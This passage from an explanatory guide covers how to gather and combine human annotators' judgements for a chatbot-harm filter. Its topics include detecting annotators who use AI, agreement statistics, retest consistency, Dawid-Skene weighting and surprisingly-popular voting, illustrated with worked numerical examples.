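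Older checks catch only some of the annotators who use AI. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds and the others took 372, so a rule against fast answers would have missed most of the suspected users. A multiple-choice comprehension question worked better, since 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

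Writing style can't reveal whether an annotator used a language model to choose a label such as "harmful". *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing annotators' labels with a language model's answers to the same items. If two annotators agree only as much as they would by copying the model, their agreement is no evidence of independent work. Detecting this copying matters because annotators who use the same model share its biases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that merely showing annotators a model's suggestion shifts their labels towards it.

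Annotators may also be falsely accused of using AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and the sign they cited most often was writing style. People who naturally write in a polished way could lose pay if they are judged by their style. The company should look for several signs before it rejects anyone's work.

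### More replies or more annotators per reply

Suppose the company can pay for 5,000 labels and has plenty of replies to choose from. It could get one label each for 5,000 replies, or 50 labels each for 100. The better choice depends on what it wants to learn.

If k annotators rate each reply from 0 to 100, the noise in its average is s/√k, as before, where s is the individual spread. An estimate of how harmful the chatbot's replies are overall has a further source of error, because the company has examined only some of them. Write t for the standard deviation of the true scores between replies. With 5,000/k replies, the error in the overall average is:

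√((t² + s²/k) / (5,000/k)) = √((k × t² + s²) / 5,000)

This increases with k, so one annotator per reply is best for estimating an overall average. With an invented t of 25, an s of 20 and no shared bias, the results are:

| Annotators per reply | Replies covered | Noise in one reply's score | Error in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 250 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
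| 50 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Some experimental evidence also supports covering more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few votes on an item predict the votes of a whole panel. In one dataset of emotion labels, the first extra vote reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the next reduced it by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items.

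Comparing two models on test data can require many more annotators per item than the three to five that projects typically use. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated such comparisons with real labels, making one model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses, and looked for the smallest number of labels that would reveal the difference. For toxic comments, accuracy against the most common label required 2,500 labels, and one annotator per comment worked best. Two measures that compared the full spread of opinion needed only 1,000 labels, with 10 or 20 annotators per comment. On DICES, the best number of annotators per item was between 40 and 100 for every measure that detected the difference.

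The company can use different numbers of annotators for different replies. If it wants a majority of three, it can start with two and ask a third only when they disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Suppose 80% of annotators would give the more common label to any reply. Two annotators would then disagree 32% of the time, so 1,000 replies would need 2,320 labels instead of 3,000, and the majority labels would be the same. This works only if the company wants a single label for each reply, since two votes give little information about how opinion divides.

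A project also should not keep adding annotators until every reply has a clear winner. If a share φ of annotators would give the less common answer, the chance that a majority of n annotators chooses it shrinks roughly as (4φ(1 − φ))^(n/2). This rate appears in the analysis for *Minority Reports* (2025). Each extra pair of annotators cuts the chance by about a third when opinion divides 80:20, but by only about 1% when it divides 55:45. At 55:45, a majority of 101 annotators would still choose the less common answer about 16% of the time.

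A sensible plan would use 2,320 labels on 1,000 replies for training. The remaining 2,680 would cover 134 other replies, with 20 annotators labelling each one. The company could use these 134 replies to test the filter and see how much people disagree.

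## Measuring agreement and finding out why people disagree

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Once several people have labelled the same replies, the company can measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose annotators A and B both label 100 of the replies. They agree that 20 are harmful and 60 are acceptable. Only A labels another 10 harmful, and only B labels the last 10 harmful. Their raw agreement is 80%.

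Some of this agreement would occur even if neither of them had read the replies. Each says "harmful" 30% of the time. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would say "harmful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of replies and "acceptable" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the annotators covered:

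kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A negative kappa means that the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with rating scales. For rating scales, the company can weight each disagreement by the square of the difference between the ratings, so that a disagreement between 20 and 80 counts 36 times as much as one between 20 and 30.

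When two annotators label everything, alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent, although James (2026) calls them equivalent in *Counting on Consensus*. In the invented batch, alpha is 0.526 and kappa is 0.524. The gap grows when one annotator is stricter, because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026), while alpha pools them. If A alone had said "harmful" on all 20 disputed replies, alpha would stay the same and kappa would rise to 0.55.

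### Why kappa can fall when agreement rises

Suppose A and B label another invented batch, in which fewer replies look harmful:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 20 | 5 |
| Both say "acceptable" | 60 | 85 |
| Only A says "harmful" | 10 | 5 |
| Only B says "harmful" | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |
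| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Raw agreement rises by ten points, yet kappa falls. Each annotator now says "harmful" only 10% of the time, and random labelling at that rate would produce 82% agreement. The annotators gained 8 of the remaining 18 points, compared with 22 of 42 in the first batch. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and rises along with raw agreement. James describes it as more stable when one label is much more common than the other.

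The fall in kappa is still useful to a company building a filter, because it reflects worse agreement on which replies to block. When A says "harmful", B agrees on 20 of 30 replies in the first batch but only 5 of 10 in the second. The raw figure doesn't show this decline because it also counts the 85 easy replies.

Kappa is almost uninformative when annotators give nearly every item the same label. Two people checked 200 pairs of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), and one accepted all 200 while the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0, because someone who accepted every pair without reading it would have agreed with the second person just as often.

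James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement score. With only 100 replies, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.34 to 0.71 in the first batch and 0.15 to 0.75 in the second, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The company should also publish the four counts so readers can see how often annotators agreed on the rarer label.

### High agreement on poor labels

Like raw agreement, kappa and alpha can't reveal a bias that annotators share. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who had coders sort television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting the coders to agree, and succeeded. But the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

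Working conditions can affect agreement too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The paper links the decline to academic pressure, which led annotators to spread later batches over more days. Annotators who work at the same time may also confer more easily, which would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

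People can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain whether one sentence followed from another. On about 13% of items, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently. New annotators may also disagree about items that earlier annotators labelled unanimously. A related paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), planned to use 12 such items for quality control, but its annotators disagreed about them.

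Labels with low agreement can still be useful, because averaging them reduces noise. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 of the original items, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data in half and found that the halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. A new group from the same pool would therefore probably give similar averages, including any shared bias.

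### Asking the same person again

Agreement between people can't show whether each person has a firm view. Suppose half the annotators in one pool always label a reply "harmful" and the other half always label it "acceptable". In another pool, everyone decides by tossing a coin. Both pools split about evenly, and two annotators agree about half the time. The company can tell the pools apart with a *retest*, showing annotators the same item again later without their earlier answer. People in the first pool will give the same label every time, while people in the second will do so only about half the time.

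Some real annotators resemble the first pool. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly on similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.33). But when they rated pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Random ratings would be that close about half the time.

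Other annotators are much less stable. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, gave 16 people the same four tasks twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. People contradicted their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and other people's labels 33.3% of the time, so people's own inconsistency could account for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between them. The share is probably lower in ordinary data, because the researchers chose items that had already caused strong disagreement. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, they found only 56 that reported testing whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

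Preference data can be just as unstable. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences are plausibly more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

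Retest scores can also be misleading. An annotator who clicks "acceptable" every time will be perfectly consistent, and one who labels at random but says "harmful" only 10% of the time will match their earlier answers 82% of the time. The company should therefore correct retest scores for chance as well. The gap between tests also matters, because annotators may remember their answers after a few minutes, and after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

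### Five causes of disagreement

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotators. They note that these interact, since an unclear rule can make annotators inconsistent, and people from different backgrounds may resolve the same ambiguity differently. For the company, it is more useful to separate five causes that call for different responses:

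| Cause | Invented example | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator misses the word "not" | Show the reply again and see whether the annotator corrects the label | Correct the label |
| An ambiguous item | "That should finish him off" could be about chess or poison | Ask what the reply means, or show the rest of the conversation | Add context, or mark the reply as ambiguous |
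| Different readings of the rule | Some annotators count politicians as a "group" | Ask annotators to explain the rule, then reword it and see whether labels change | Rewrite the rule and relabel the replies it affects |
| No settled opinion | An annotator has never thought about whether a chatbot should flatter people | Retest after some days and with equivalent wording | Offer "cannot say", and give unstable labels little or no weight |
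| A difference in values | A devout annotator and a secular one judge a joke about religion | Check that both keep their answers and understand the joke and the rule in the same way | Keep both answers and decide openly whose standard to follow |

The type of question is a first clue to why annotators disagree. Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale from observable to subjective. If people disagree about how often a name appears in a document, somebody has miscounted. What an image shows can be somewhat ambiguous. Deciding whether a remark is sexist requires people to draw on their own beliefs, so the researchers expect reasonable annotators to differ.

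The company can then start by asking annotators to label the same items again. If an annotator changes a label and can point to something they misread, the first label was probably a slip. If they change it again on a third showing, or when only the wording changes, they probably have no settled opinion. If the labels stay the same, the company still has to ask how each person understood the text and the rule before it attributes the disagreement to values, because people can apply different readings consistently.

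Asking people whether an item is ambiguous may not work, because each reader often sees only one meaning. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* let annotators choose several labels, but they chose just one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation came from annotators who each chose a single label but disagreed with one another.

These tests are better at finding patterns across many replies than at diagnosing a single one. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that items are subjective if people disagree on them but each person is consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if people are also inconsistent. To check this, two researchers labelled each item "subjective", "ambiguous" or "straightforward". Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and even after they settled their differences, the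 categories didn't explain the consistency scores. *Consistency is Key* says that the experiments failed to validate the idea. This may be partly because the sample was small, or because one item often has several causes of disagreement.

### Do recorded preferences reflect real ones?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should answer this question before deciding how to combine preferences. They start from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, which found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Converse called these answers *non-attitudes*, because people gave them without holding a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds of doubtful answer: *constructed preferences*, which people assemble on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and *measurement artifacts*, which come from faults in the process, such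 as a misunderstood task.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms.

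The 35.7% figure from PluriHarms overstates the problem. It means that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings had large gaps, but those ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, and PluriHarms classifies four of the seven as differing in meaning. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school records. Annotators who rated the request for personal details as much more harmful were responding sensibly, but their ratings still counted towards the 35.7%. About 106 of the 240 large gaps were in the direction that the paper's own classification treats as correct.

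The other three pairs are better evidence because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent. Scores still differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to defeat a reactor's safety systems. The wording may still have changed the meaning slightly. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, for example, only one prompt said that the person would not exploit the weaknesses.

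PRISM allows a stricter test, because some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a real opinion that had not yet settled. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

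These 44 cases show that unstable ratings exist. The researchers acknowledge that the cases can't show how common such ratings are in the data as a whole, because they selected only cases where the scores differed. The classification also depended on judgement. The researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

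The way PRISM collected its ratings suggests another explanation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people rated up to four responses together at the start of a conversation, on a slider that hid the number. The same greeting might therefore get a high score next to three poor responses and a lower one next to three good ones. The scores would still be unreliable as absolute measures, but people may have preferred some responses to others.

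Kirk and colleagues also found that people's general wishes can be stable. When they showed 530 PRISM participants what each had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, although seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. Single judgements were less consistent. When participants both rated and ranked four models in the same session, the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

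### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as between unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two groups should have had similar averages.

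But the ratio doesn't measure consistency directly. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different scores to different prompts on the same theme. Someone who rates every prompt about privacy close to 100 will have a low ratio and a high average for that theme, even if they paid no more attention than other annotators. Part of the correlation may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

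The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Another 11 flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two.

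Either figure is large enough to matter to a company building a filter, but neither shows that the new verdicts were better. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts (64% were at the middle three of eleven harm levels), and small changes to a panel can easily flip a close vote. Repeating the simulation with random halves of the pool would show how many flips to expect by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves reward models. A company that removed its less consistent annotators might get a stricter filter rather than a more accurate one.

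The two teams also interpret disagreement in PluriHarms differently. Li and colleagues see it as a sign of people's differing values and found that annotators' traits predicted some of it. But the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Much of the remaining variation could reflect unstable judgements as well as values that the questionnaires didn't capture.

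### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors they describe are systematic. The errors depend on the wording of a prompt or the design of a task, so they don't cancel out as ordinary reward models assume. The researchers are sympathetic to the rival view that a richer statistical model of noise could allow for unreliable answers, so that developers don't need to ask whether each answer is a real preference. Some existing models already give less weight to unreliable annotators. But a better noise model would have to represent the systematic patterns explicitly, and they think behavioural science can show which ones to include.

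Better models could help, but they also need suitable data. If each annotator judges a reply only once, annotators who are firmly divided look the same as annotators who answer at random. A model could still separate the two groups by assuming that each person judges similar replies alike, but the PluriHarms pairs show how hard it is to decide which items are similar enough. Asking annotators to judge the identical item again avoids most of that difficulty.

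Ghafouri and colleagues also address the objection that the inconsistent annotators may not have been paying attention. They note that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators rated obvious cases sensibly. This makes general carelessness less likely, but people who pass an attention check can still misread a technical prompt later. The success of RLHF does not rule out such errors either. The researchers suggest that the errors may be harmless in everyday use, or that the people who evaluate the finished models may make the same errors as those who trained them.

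The company could retest its own annotators to see how consistent they are, and this would take few extra labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, or 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For the company's 5,000 labels, 5% would mean 250 extra labels, enough to test about 16 annotators with 15 repeats each. Even 20 repeats give only a rough score, because an annotator who matches their earlier answers 75% of the time has a margin of error of about 19 points. The company could use these scores to find people who answer almost at random, but not to rank the rest.

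## Combining several judgements into one label

The company's filter needs one label for each reply, but the annotators often disagree. A majority vote is the simplest way to settle on one. Other methods give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, or use people's predictions of how others will answer.

### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that explains when majority voting works. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing the correct one. If that chance is above 50%, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and a very large one is almost certain to, whereas if the chance is below 50%, a larger jury does worse.

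Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time. All three members of a panel are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for other panels gives:

| Annotators | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
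| 3 | 78.4% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 63.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 2% |

The last column shows how a crowd can amplify a common mistake, and this also happens with real experts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Most artworks are cheap, so each professional sensibly leaned towards a low price for an unfamiliar piece, and the vote counted the same background knowledge once per person.

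A good average can hide this problem. Suppose the company's annotators are right 80% of the time on ordinary replies but only 30% of the time on replies containing slang, which make up a fifth of the total. Their average accuracy is still 70%. But a majority vote of eleven annotators would be right on only 81% of replies, not 92%. A huge panel would be right on 80%, because it would get nearly every ordinary reply right and nearly every slang reply wrong.

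### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

The errors in the slang example are correlated, because when one annotator is wrong about a reply, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Survey statisticians describe the cost of such correlation with an effective number of raters, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation for yes/no votes. Write p for each annotator's accuracy and r for the correlation between any two annotators' errors. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1 − p). The average score of n annotators then has variance:

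p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent annotators, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, eleven annotators are worth 11/3, or about 3.7, independent ones. A panel of 101 is worth about 4.8, and even the largest panel is worth no more than 1/r, which is 5.

The effective number describes how much an average varies, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with a different kind of correlation. Suppose that all the annotators copy one person's answer on 20% of replies and judge independently on the rest, and that each annotator is right 70% of the time in both cases. The correlation is 0.2, close to the 0.19 in the slang example. Yet a majority of eleven would be right 88% of the time, and a majority of a huge panel 94%. The company therefore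 needs to know which replies the annotators get wrong together, as well as how strongly their errors are correlated.

Correlations between judges' errors can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could never raise this number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely above its best member's 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Committees of reward models can have the same problem.

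Kohli estimated that ten human annotators on this kind of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is better than the models' figure, but the comparison favours people because the majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answer for each pair. A bias that most people shared could therefore not count as an error.

### Weighting annotators with the Dawid–Skene model

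A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. If the company knew how often each annotator made each kind of mistake, it could weight their votes accordingly. Check items would give it some of this information. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it from the labels alone. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where nobody may know the true answer. Their method has four steps:

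1. Guess the label of each reply, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate an error table for each annotator by comparing their answers with the guesses, and estimate how common harmful replies are.
3. Use the tables to calculate a new probability that each reply is harmful. This gives more weight to annotators with fewer estimated errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A reply with an 80% probability of being harmful counts as 0.8 of a harmful reply and 0.2 of an acceptable one.

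Take one reply in the third step. Annotator A, who is 90% accurate, labels it harmful, while B and C, who are each 60% accurate, label it acceptable. Suppose half of all replies are harmful. If this one is harmful, A is right and the others are wrong, and the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is acceptable, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the reply is harmful is therefore:

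0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%

The majority says "acceptable", but the weighted answer is "harmful". It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh A. The weighted answer also depends on how common harmful replies are. If only 10% of replies were harmful, the same three answers would give a 31% probability that this reply is harmful, and the weighted answer would be "acceptable" too.

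An error table also captures habits that a single accuracy score would miss. An invented annotator who is quick to object might have this one:

| True label | Says "harmful" | Says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Acceptable | 30% | 70% |

A "harmful" label from this annotator raises the odds that the reply is harmful only about threefold (95/30), while an "acceptable" label raises the odds that it is acceptable fourteenfold (70/5). An annotator who swapped the two buttons and was wrong 90% of the time would be as informative as annotator A, because the model would learn to reverse their answers.

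The model can identify A as the best annotator from how often the three agree with each other. If they make mistakes independently, A will agree with B and with C on 58% of replies each, while B and C will agree with each other on only 52%. Weak annotators rarely agree with each other more than chance would predict, so the higher agreement in the pairs that include A must come mostly from A's accuracy.

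It can take several rounds to work this out, and Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". Measured against the majority vote, A would at first seem 82% accurate and B and C 76%, because B and C can outvote A. With those figures, the disputed reply has only a 31% probability of being harmful. Each round raises A's weight relative to the others', and the probability passes 50% in the sixth round and eventually reaches 80%.

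The company could train its filter directly on the final probabilities, without turning them into firm labels. It could do much the same with soft labels, which record how the annotators' votes split.

### When the weights are wrong

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. When most of them share an error, their agreement raises the model's estimate of their accuracy. Suppose four of the company's five annotators label harmless replies in slang as harmful, and the fifth, who speaks the dialect, labels them acceptable. The model will estimate that the fifth annotator often misses harmful replies, and give less weight to that annotator's "acceptable" labels on every reply, including those without slang. A majority vote would also get the slang replies wrong, but it would still give the fifth annotator's labels full weight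 on the rest.

Copied answers cause a similar problem. When three independent annotators, each 70% accurate, give a reply the same label, they are right 93% of the time, assuming both labels were equally likely beforehand. If all three pasted the question into the same chatbot, and it is 70% accurate, they are right only 70% of the time. The model would probably estimate their accuracy at more than 70%, because they always agree.

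In the worst case, the model can reverse every label, because the agreement figures for A, B and C would be the same if A were right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Starting the algorithm from a majority vote usually prevents this. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that a reversal becomes likely when more than half of the labels are wrong. They also warn that estimates of ability could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views.

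The Dawid–Skene model also has many numbers to estimate. On a five-point scale, each annotator's error table contains 20 separate probabilities, and the model doesn't account for 4 being closer to 5 than to 1. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from model judges, uses the order of the scale and needs only five numbers per judge. The paper concludes that Dawid–Skene needs more items to reach the same accuracy.

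### How it compares with majority voting

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets for which they had both crowd labels and known answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of a category's items a method finds with how many of its choices are right. A perfect score is 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the annotators' accuracy, in percentage points:

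| Task | Labels per item | Spread | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 5.6 | 17 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Animals that look alike | 5.0 | 15 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Photos of everyday objects and animals, three labels each | 3 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
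| Similar photos, many labels each | 51 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Dawid–Skene did better than a plain vote where annotators differed a lot in accuracy, although its lead on the sentence task could be due to chance. Where annotators were about equally good, weighting them helped little, and with three labels per photo the method did slightly worse than the vote. Newer models that also estimate each item's difficulty scored best on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins.

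The gain over majority voting also depends on the annotators in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026). Dawid–Skene was six to seven points more accurate than majority voting, but the lead shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without annotators who deliberately gave bad answers. A simpler method, which gave each annotator a single weight, barely improved on majority voting. Its results were identical to majority voting with three annotators, where one can overrule the other two only by carrying more weight than both combined.

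Majority voting can also beat more complex models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this happened when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators labelled each item. In Kohli's panel of language models, where errors were strongly correlated, the Dawid–Skene model reached 70.7% accuracy, 1.3 points below the majority vote.

The company could sensibly run both methods and have an expert review the replies on which they differ. It can also fill in the error tables directly from check items with known answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) treats a weighted vote based on these tables as the ideal, and Dawid–Skene as an approximation for when the answers are unknown. But each annotator would have to label enough check items of both kinds, because one who has seen only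 five harmful items could seem 80% accurate on them after a single mistake.

### Turning pairwise choices into scores

Comparisons need a different method, because the result should be a score for each response rather than one label. Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, given earlier in terms of the gap between two scores. It has an equivalent form that is easier to work with by hand. Give each response a positive strength, equal to e raised to the power of its score. Then:

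P(A chosen over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose annotators choose response A over B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and B over C two-thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1). Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results. The model predicts that annotators would choose A over C with probability 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, even if nobody had compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore rank a large set of responses.

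The prediction depends on the assumption that one number captures everything that matters about a response. If annotators preferred C to A, perhaps because that pair drew their attention to a different quality, no set of strengths could fit all three results. As Liu and colleagues point out, the data determine only the differences between scores. Doubling every strength in the example would leave every prediction unchanged. The standard model also treats every annotator's choice as equally reliable.

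### When the minority knows better

Weighting annotators by their track record requires many items, but Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that can find a correct minority view on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes and expect 90% of others to agree. The remaining 40% know about Harrisburg but realise that many others don't, so they expect 60% to say yes. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses the same figures. The average prediction is:

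0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Only 60% say yes, well below the prediction. "No" is therefore more popular than people expected, and the method correctly chooses it over the majority's answer.

The company could use the method on a reply that recommends mixing two cleaning products without mentioning that they give off a poisonous gas. Suppose that 70% of annotators call the reply acceptable and expect 90% of annotators to do the same. The other 30% know some chemistry and call it harmful, but expect 80% to call it acceptable. The average prediction is that 87% will call the reply acceptable, but only 70% do, so the method would label it harmful.

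The mathematical guarantee depends on strong assumptions. There must be a correct answer, and people must have enough evidence between them to identify it. Their private evidence must be independent. They must also know roughly how a crowd would vote if each answer were true, and reason correctly from that knowledge. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of people. Failing to meet these assumptions can do limited harm. For example, if everyone guesses that others will split 50:50, the method gives the same result as a majority vote, as the economist Aurélien Baillon notes in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*.

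Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It worked best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but made only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because people usually predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for surprise. But the researchers chose many questions that tend to mislead a crowd. The state capital questions always named the state's largest city, and the majority had been wrong on about half of the general knowledge questions in pilot tests. The method would probably make less difference to ordinary labels, where the majority is usually right.

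*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that a version of the surprising vote for language models did no better than a majority vote. The paper suggests that this is because models have much weaker systematic biases than people do. Kohli's results make that doubtful, at least for judging sentences, because on 51 of 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong. Another possibility is that a surprising vote helps only if some members know something the others don't.

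The method also doesn't suit disputes about values. If more annotators than expected found a joke about religion insulting, the company would learn that people had underestimated how common that opinion was, but not whether to follow it. For factual questions, the second answer takes extra time and the method needs more than two or three people, so the company should probably use the method only for important replies that require specialist knowledge.

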